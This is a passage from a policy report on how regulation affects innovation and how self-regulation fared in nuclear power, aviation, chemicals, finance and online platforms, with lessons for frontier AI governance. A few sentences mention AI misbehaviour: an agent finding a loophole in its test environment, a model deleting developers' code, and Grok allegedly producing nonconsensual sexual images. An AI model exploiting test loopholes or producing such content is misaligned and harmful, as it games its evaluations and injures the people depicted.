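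The study has no untreated group. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, between 38% and 50% did. Janßen and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but we would also expect similar rates if the cause had nothing to do with Europe.

A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that one such cause was Google's purge of outdated and low-quality apps from its store, the first in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

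The critique seriously weakens the finding about apps that left, but it doesn't explain the fall in new ones, because new apps also fell by half in Apple's store. That decline began in 2017, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the law did reduce the number of apps, though probably by less than the headline figures.

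### French companies with 49 employees

A French company that hires its fiftieth worker must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and accept a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study whether companies avoid growing. France has unusually many companies with just under 50 employees, and fewer of them hold patents than expected for their size.

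Companies with 49 employees might be unusual for many reasons, so the researchers also studied how companies reacted when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

The researchers used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. In the model, this lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and are less certain than the pattern around the threshold. The rules reduced only minor patents and had no negative effect on radical inventions. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for an invention big enough to justify the cost.

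An AI law with a threshold could have a similar effect. A laboratory that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model could stop just below 10²⁶ and lose hardly any capability. This would cost the economy very little, but the public would lose whatever protection the law was supposed to provide.

### Not knowing what the rule will be

Some of the cost of regulation comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. Ariel Stern (2014) studied this in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, using data on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new product category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second.

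The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on how it will judge a type of device. Stern found nine types for which it published guidance after approving several products. Once the guidance was out, approval took about 40%, or 6.1 months, less time. The law was the same and companies still had to prove that their devices were safe, but now they knew which tests to run and how to present the results.

The sample is small, with only nine device types, and the FDA chose when to publish guidance. It may have done so once it understood a device well, in which case reviews might have become faster anyway. Stern's conclusion that the newness of the technology explained little of the delay is also uncertain. The test that separates new technology from a new product category has such a wide margin of error that new technology could have added as much as ten months.

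*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of Stern's study, found that small companies were less likely to go first. The delay cost a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market, which is harder to afford for a company with little cash. If the same is true of AI, regulators could help startups considerably by publishing model safety frameworks and examples of acceptable tests, without weakening any requirement.

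### Costs and avoided harms

The venture and app studies measure deals and apps, not the harm that people avoided, so both would count it as a loss if the GDPR closed a startup that secretly sold its users' locations. Jia, Jin and Wagman say that a fall in investment could be good for society if harmful companies never open. The app study estimates that the law reduced the value consumers get from apps by 32%, but it doesn't put a value on privacy. It also finds that new apps became less intrusive. The share asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% before the law to 44% afterwards, although part of that fall was an older trend.

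The French study has the same limit. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen write that they have estimated the costs of the rules, and that the rules could still be worth having if society values job security highly enough.

Research on medical devices comes closer to measuring how rules affect both innovation and safety. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that when the FDA loosened its rules for certain devices, more companies entered the market and innovation rose, especially among small firms. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. This is good evidence that stricter rules are not always safer, and it supports David Sacks's view that liability can sometimes replace approval. But relying on liability requires victims who can sue and harms frequent enough to count, and the worst AI risks meet neither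 condition.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares device rules in Europe and the United States and concludes that American testing requirements were close to the best level, while Europe would have gained from more testing. The two findings are compatible because a regulator can be about right on average and still too strict with well-understood devices.

### Which AI companies the thresholds reach

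The table applies the AI laws to five hypothetical companies that operate in California, New York and the EU. The training costs assume the same chips as before, at $2 an hour.

| Company | Training cost | California and New York | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells an AI receptionist that runs on a rented model; $3 million in revenue | None | Not covered | Not covered |
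| Trains a small general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | $4 million | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Trains with 3 × 10²⁵ operations; $20 million in revenue | $42 million | Not covered | Heavier duties for systemic risk |
| Trains with 2 × 10²⁶ operations; $100 million in revenue | $280 million | Covered, but with lighter duties | Heavier duties for systemic risk |
| Trains with 2 × 10²⁶ operations; $2 billion in revenue | $280 million | All duties | Heavier duties for systemic risk |

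Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the last row, and most startups belong in the first. The claim that safety rules crush small companies is stronger in Europe, where a training run costing about $14 million can reach the threshold for systemic risk. A startup could pay for that with one good funding round and would then have many of the same duties as Google.

The first company still has to obey the GDPR if it handles Europeans' data, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A small AI company is more likely to struggle with these rules than with a law on frontier models.

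### What compliance costs AI companies

None of the frontier laws has been enforceable for a full year, so nobody can know their annual cost yet. If a large developer needed, for example, ten extra staff at $400,000 each and a $1 million audit, it would spend $5 million. That would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

Figures are available for medical software, which includes many AI products. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that getting a medical device certified in the EU takes a median of 19 to 22 months. A startup that spends $300,000 a month would spend about $6 million in that time. A substantial share of the wait comes before the technical assessment starts or after it ends, so that time adds cost but no testing.

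The figures come from a voluntary industry survey, which companies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. From 2028, the bodies that certify devices will have to publish their waiting times. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* adds that a lack of knowledge about the rules can keep medical software companies, especially startups, out of the market, which fits Stern's findings.

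Early data on AI funding will be hard to interpret. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, had considerably smaller effects before it began to apply in 2018 than afterwards, so deals made in 2026 may reveal little about New York's law. The number of deals is a better measure than total investment, because one laboratory that raises $30 billion outweighs a thousand startups that raise $20 million each. But if small AI startups in California got fewer deals in 2026, the state's frontier law could hardly be the direct cause, since it doesn't apply to them. It could still have an indirect effect if investors expected the legislature to lower the law's threshold.

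### Whether rules help startups win trust

Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules help small companies. A hospital that has never heard of a startup may buy from a famous competitor, even if the startup's product is better. If both products have passed the same independent test, the hospital has less reason to rely on the competitor's reputation. The comparison of European and American device rules gives this argument some support, because its results are consistent with buyers learning something valuable from the stricter American tests.

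The GDPR is a less encouraging example. INFORMS reports that investment fell by more in startups that sell to consumers than in those that sell to businesses. Consumer startups should have gained the most if the law had made people trust unfamiliar companies with their data. One difference is that a device test gives buyers information about a particular product, while the GDPR mostly sets rules for how companies behave, and customers can't easily see whether companies follow them.

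California may soon provide a better test, because SB 813 will let AI developers buy verification without requiring it. Small companies will pay for verification if their customers value the result. They will probably pay to verify qualities those customers care about, such as whether an AI system misses tumors on a scan. A hospital has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the same system can't help a stranger make a weapon.

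## Self-regulation in nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance

Self-regulation has worked well in American nuclear power and less well in the chemical industry. Both industries began regulating themselves after a disaster at one company made the public distrust all of them. The histories of these industries, and of aviation and finance, are weak evidence about cause and effect, because nobody knows how each would have done under a different system. But they cover decades and include severe accidents, which are too rare to study in a field experiment.

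### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, and about half of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, yet it turned much of the public against every company that ran a reactor.

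Those companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a closed yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

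Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, describes close links between the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer. The operators own this insurer, so they pay for damage to each other's plants. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, and federal rules require a plant to have property insurance, so a company expelled from INPO would struggle to keep its reactors running.

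The operators also share the cost of harm to the public. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Much of that money would come from a pool that all operators pay into after a serious accident anywhere in the country. Each operator could owe more than $150 million for every reactor it runs, even if another company caused the accident. The pool greatly reduces the judgment-proof problem, though harm above the cap would still fall on victims or taxpayers.

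Even so, INPO needed the government. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to close because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes this case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had by then twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

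Plants improved a great deal. The average American reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. In 1980, reactors produced 56% of the electricity they could have, and in 2000 they produced 88%. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but we can't measure how much, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules in the same years, and deregulated electricity markets later gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running.

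In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors had both missed the damage.

### Near misses in aviation

A failure to pass on a warning also led to aviation's best-known reporting system. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

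The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports of pilots' mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

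In the late 1990s, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members study accident data and agree on the most promising fixes. They aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years and reported a fall of 83%. The team can't punish an airline that ignores its advice, but the FAA can, and the FAA made some fixes compulsory, such as equipment that warns pilots of high ground. Aircraft and engines were becoming more reliable anyway, so the team's work doesn't account for the whole improvement.

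American passenger airlines then went almost sixteen years without a crash that killed more than one person. This ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found records showing that helicopters and airliners had already come too close to each other near that airport 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they came very close. The FAA had the data but hadn't acted on it.

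### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation also has the clearest failure of delegated oversight. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checks for it. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing managers chose them and supervised their work.

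Boeing's software for the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed didn't know that. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

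A House committee's investigation found that some of the causes lay in the delegation of certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. The Gujarat audits had the same weakness, since the company being audited chose its auditors.

But the FAA also performed badly at the work it kept for itself. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The MAX is therefore a better argument for giving the government enough skilled people to notice when a company is wrong, and for having it choose the company's inspectors, than for simply moving a task from a company to the government. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA some control over the choice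 of inspectors by requiring it to approve the employees whom manufacturers select.

### What AI developers could copy

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be useful because developers can direct their expertise and resources at new risks. They make five recommendations to AI industry groups and two to national regulators. The histories of INPO and the 737 MAX suggest that the regulators' role is at least as important as the industry's.

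The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers coordinate their work on risk, is the obvious candidate for AI's version of INPO. According to Lawfare, every major laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, but it has no legal powers, compulsory membership or government oversight. A reactor owner could lose its insurance by leaving INPO, while a developer that disliked the forum's standards could leave and keep its customers.

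Frontier AI shares some of nuclear power's advantages for self-regulation. There are so few developers that their leaders can all meet in one room, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a rare and widely reported disaster at one developer would hurt them all, as Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry.

The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI laboratories is that the laboratories compete with each other. In the 1980s, most nuclear utilities were local monopolies that sold power at prices set by state regulators. A plant in Georgia lost nothing by teaching a plant in Ohio how to avoid a shutdown, and a utility could often recover the cost of safety work from its customers. AI laboratories sell to the same customers, and a laboratory that showed a rival's engineers how it trains and tests its models might give away its lead. Laboratories could still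 share reports of accidents and near misses, which reveal less than a two-week inspection would.

Incident reporting would require AI developers to agree on what to report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Ortega's recommendation that they decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Such events are harder to define for AI than for aviation. The distance between two aircraft that pass too close together can be measured, but if an AI agent finds a hole in its test environment and doesn't use it, one laboratory might call this a near miss and another might call it good behavior. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests aviation's compulsory incident reports as a model for AI but accepts that the analogy is imperfect, partly because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

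NASA's role would be easier to copy. An organization with no power to punish could take reports from engineers at any laboratory, remove the names and warn the other laboratories. It wouldn't stop a developer determined to take risks, but it would address the problem that preceded both Three Mile Island and the TWA crash, in which one company knew about a danger that another needed to know about.

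### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following year, the company had a leak at a plant in West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

A chemical company couldn't do much about the industry's reputation alone. When Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants, it found that those within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* cites this survey and adds that companies also wanted to head off stricter laws. Some insurers offered discounts of up to 30% on pollution cover to companies that implemented the industry's new standards.

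The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a program that began in Canada. The American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Its codes included more than 100 management practices, covering subjects from emergency planning to worker safety. But King and Lenox point out that the codes required companies to adopt practices without requiring them to achieve particular results. For example, a company had to have a program for reducing waste, but in principle it could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

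Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside the company had to check. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other.

King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002), in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that the sample contained about 1,500 companies and that the researchers adjusted for the size of each plant and what it made. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

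But members and non-members might have differed in other ways. If companies joined because they expected their pollution to become a problem, members would compare badly with non-members even if the program helped them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods predicts whether a company would join from the characteristics of its other plants. If a company's plant in Texas makes it likely to join, its plant in Ohio comes under the program for reasons unrelated to the Ohio plant's pollution, so researchers can see what effect membership has there.

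Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of decline. The estimate is valid only if a company's other plants affect pollution in Ohio solely through membership. A company that moved dirty production from Texas to Ohio would violate that assumption. But two studies using different methods did not find the promised benefit, so it is unlikely that the program reduced pollution much in its early years.

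The same pair, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a very different result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 plants over the same period and estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. In their presentation of the research, they describe reportable accidents as those with at least one death or three people in hospital, and put the industry's yearly losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion.

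A 69% reduction is surprisingly large for a program with no outside checks. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the researchers used government pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. They assumed this pressure had no other effect on accidents, but a company in trouble over pollution might also hire better managers or replace old pipes, and either could prevent an explosion. The true effect is probably smaller, but there is no particular reason to think it was zero.

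The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's plant, injures its staff and gets into the newspapers, so managers benefit from learning how other companies prevent one. Ordinary emissions drift over the neighbors and cost the company very little. Advice from other companies may be enough to fix a problem that hurts the company itself, but the company needs another reason to reduce harm to other people. For AI, this suggests that developers will readily share ways to stop a model from deleting their own code, but will need more pressure to reduce the risk that it helps someone make a weapon.

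Responsible Care did help with the problem that had prompted it, which was that an accident at one chemical company harmed others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the program started. That was a success for the companies, but it could also weaken self-regulation over time, because a company has less reason to police others when it no longer suffers for their accidents.

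In 2005, the trade association began requiring its American members to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that researchers still disagreed about whether such voluntary programs work. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cover only the years before certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes in accidents at 1,136 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant average effect of certification.

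The study doesn't prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are uncommon, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the cheapest improvements. But the certifiers checked a company's management system, and a company with excellent paperwork can still have an old pressure valve. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could disappoint for the same reason, since they check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe.

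### Brokers and the body that polices them

FINRA has more power to punish than any other self-regulator in these industries. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the stock market crash of 1929. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the SEC's supervision, and one of these became FINRA's main predecessor. FINRA says it now oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration has considered a similar body for AI.

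The Cato Institute (2026) points out that most brokers can't operate without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Over time, the government has also come to decide more of the rules and review more of the decisions. The Cato Institute thinks some of this expansion was justified.

In the 1990s, FINRA's predecessor owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. The self-regulator had far better data than the two economists but hadn't stopped the practice. The SEC censured the self-regulator in 1996, and it agreed to spend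 another $100 million on enforcement. The case is at least one precedent for David Sacks's worry that AI laboratories would use a safety agreement to form a cartel.

Brokers' disciplinary records are also evidence of how well FINRA deters misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) examined the records of every American financial adviser registered between 2005 and 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

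About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found new jobs in the industry within a year. At those rates, roughly 72 of every 100 advisers who committed misconduct would still be in the industry a year later. Those who were rehired tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records of misconduct.

The study shows that a self-regulator with strong powers may leave many known offenders in business, but it can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, which might be far more. The researchers could do the study only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and no AI body publishes such records for developers. FINRA has since adopted a rule that lets it require firms with especially bad histories to set money aside for future claims. This reduces the judgment-proof problem for the riskiest members without charging everyone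 else, and an AI regulator could do the same.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The credit rating agencies were private companies, not a self-regulatory organization, but governments relied on them as if they were public inspectors. Under banking and pension rules, whether an institution could hold an investment depended partly on its rating. The banks that created mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

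Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage investments every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Some of this was honest error, since the agencies, like most of the industry, underestimated how far house prices could fall. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang found in a 2012 study of 916 complex debt deals that a leading agency had often departed from its own model in ways that gave more of the debt a top rating. The government had made the agencies' ratings very valuable, and then in 2006 it passed a law forbidding the SEC to regulate how the agencies reached them.

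In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also warns against a system that would benefit a few established developers and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports both points, because the self-regulator served its members until an outside agency intervened.

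The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls the complaint that self-regulatory bodies like FINRA are opaque and unaccountable, but defends one for AI because the technology moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. This is a good reason to let a private body write technical standards, which Steele's position allows, but it doesn't explain who would stop that body from going easy on its members. Public oversight can fail too. The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud for years and failed to uncover it.

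### Promises under inspection

Comparing whole industries cannot isolate the effect of government pressure, because they differ in too many other ways. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) makes a closer comparison, among American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had taken up a government offer of lower penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The study examined which of the participating plants improved.

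Companies were more likely to keep their promise when regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep a promise made while the government was explicitly threatening them with penalties. A company in that position may promise whatever makes the threat go away. Frequent inspections, by contrast, continue after the promise and reassure a company that its rivals aren't cheating.

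Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. The plants weren't chosen at random, and air pollution is easier to inspect than an AI model. Still, governments should expect that the AI developers they have most reason to worry about will be the least likely to keep voluntary safety commitments.

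## Self-governance in fast-moving technology sectors

New technology companies often start selling before any law covers their product, so for some years their own promises are the main rules. Websites, social networks, video game publishers, gene-splicing laboratories and self-driving car companies all went through this. Video game publishers and retailers kept their promises best. Websites did badly by the government's measure, and Congress still hasn't passed the general privacy law that officials asked for in 2000.

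### Privacy on early websites

In the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, hoped that websites would protect their visitors' personal data voluntarily. It judged them by four principles:

- **Notice:** telling visitors what data the site collects and what it does with them
- **Choice:** letting visitors refuse uses beyond the one they gave the data for
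- **Access:** letting visitors see their data and correct mistakes
- **Security:** taking reasonable steps to protect the data

The first survey, which the FTC published in 1998, found that 92% of 674 commercial sites collected personal information but only 14% gave visitors any notice of what they did with it. Of 212 sites for children, 89% collected data from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control. Congress passed a children's privacy law that year. The FTC gave companies more time to protect everyone else's privacy voluntarily, and did so again in 1999, when a Georgetown University survey found that only 10% of busy sites had disclosures that touched on all four principles.

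The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) examined a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. Nearly all collected personal information, and 88% of the random sample now had at least one privacy disclosure. But among sites that collected personal information, only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the most popular group followed all four principles even partly. Dropping access and security, the two hardest principles to put into practice, raised the figures to 41% and 60%.

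The industry had also set up seal programs, which let a site display a badge if it followed certain rules and accepted monitoring. Only 8% of the sites in the random sample displayed a badge. Sites without one could continue as before, so the programs had little influence over the sites that most needed them.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to send Congress the report, which asked for a law making all four principles compulsory. Orson Swindle wrote a 27-page dissent, and the FTC (2000) quoted his complaint that the majority had not weighed the costs of legislation against its benefits. In the dissent, part of the FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, he objected that no result would ever be high enough to satisfy the majority. He had a point, because the FTC had never named a figure that would count as success, and the share of sites touching on all four principles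 had roughly doubled in a year. But the survey measured only what sites promised. Some surely broke their promises, so the share that actually protected their visitors was probably below 20%.

Congress never passed the law, and the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, thought it was too soon to conclude that it could write a workable one. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) proposed instead to spend 50% more on protecting privacy and to punish companies that broke their published policies. A company that promises not to sell its customers' data and then sells it anyway has deceived those customers, and the FTC can act against deception without a privacy law. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a company can avoid the risk of punishment by promising less.

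Muris was more willing to replace self-regulation where the harm was simple. People who wanted fewer sales calls had to rely on a voluntary list run by the marketing industry's trade association, or ask each company to stop. He recommended a national list with legal force. The FTC opened one in 2003, and people registered about 50 million phone numbers within three months.

General privacy bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024, and lawmakers introduced a third in April 2026, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). The main dispute is over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws. Lawmakers from California and elsewhere have opposed this, and the FRONTIER Act ran into the same dispute over AI. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reports that 23 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws. It complains that differences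 between these laws raise costs and wants a single national framework, which technology companies might have had twenty years ago if Congress had followed the FTC's advice.

### Europe's code on disinformation

In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a voluntary EU code on disinformation, meaning false or misleading information that people create or spread to make money or deceive the public. Each company chose which of the code's 15 commitments to accept, decided how to carry them out and reported on its own progress once a year.

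The European Commission staff's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) found some progress after the code's first year. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms began to label political advertisements and archive them publicly. Facebook's archive recorded about 444,000 such advertisements in six months, at a cost of €31.5 million. Colliver's *Cracking the Code* (2020), an evaluation for a research institute, also found the most progress on political advertising.

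For most of the other commitments, nobody could tell whether the companies' work had made any difference. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but this global figure did not show how many remained in, for example, Poland. The companies had also promised to define "issue-based advertising" (paid messages about subjects such as immigration), but only Facebook did. They had promised to appoint an outside organization to review their reports, but never did.

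The code didn't bind companies that stayed out of it either. When the staff wrote their assessment, WhatsApp had not signed, and neither had any advertisers, although advertising pays for many of the websites that spread false stories. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some disinformation spread on platforms outside the code. The Commission concluded that the code's shortcomings were mainly due to its self-regulatory nature, according to *Disinformation* (2020), a release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

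The companies agreed to a stricter code in 2022. At about the same time, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The plan was that following the code would be good evidence that a platform was obeying the Act, and outside auditors would check every year whether the platform had kept its commitments.

X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023, as Agence Europe notes. The other large platforms then reduced their commitments shortly before the audits were due to start. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that the average number of measures each service accepted fell by 31% between 2022 and January 2025, from about 77 of the 132 available to 53. The number of accepted measures that support fact-checkers fell by 64%. LinkedIn dropped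 all of its fact-checking measures, calling them disproportionate to its risks, although its own assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking measures on condition that similar services did the same.

Democracy Reporting International campaigns on this issue and had signed the code itself, but its counts come from the companies' own documents. They support the claim that companies withdraw promises once keeping them becomes burdensome. TikTok's condition also fits the claim that cautious companies lose ground to competitors. The number of promises is still a poor measure of conduct, because a company might keep doing something it no longer promises to do, and some of the dropped measures were only administrative. Governments that plan to make AI developers' voluntary commitments enforceable should expect some withdrawals too, because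 a developer has good reason to trim its safety framework before an auditor starts checking it.

The code gained its new legal standing on 1 July 2025, but much more of the pressure now comes from the Act itself. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and in July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply with the rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The Chinese marketplace AliExpress was fined €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

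The compulsory reports have some of the faults of the voluntary ones. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the compulsory reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. X is under investigation because its chatbot Grok may have produced sexual images of people without their consent, but its risk report discusses such images mostly as material that people make elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

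Platforms hire and pay their auditors, but the auditors have been more willing to criticize them than the Gujarat trial might suggest. Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, yet Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age. Frank audits need enforcement to change what platforms do, so the Commission's power to fine matters more than the reports.

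### Age ratings for video games

In December 1993, two US senators held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have created a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced an acceptable system of its own within a year. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994. The board gives games age ratings based on their content, such as "M" for people aged 17 and over.

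At first, the ratings did little to stop children from buying violent games. Starting in 2000, the FTC sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without their parents to try to buy products meant for older customers. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Product | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated video game | 85% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 13% |
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
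| R-rated film on DVD | Not tested | 81% | 71% | 47% | 38% |
| Music with a warning label | 85% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 64% |

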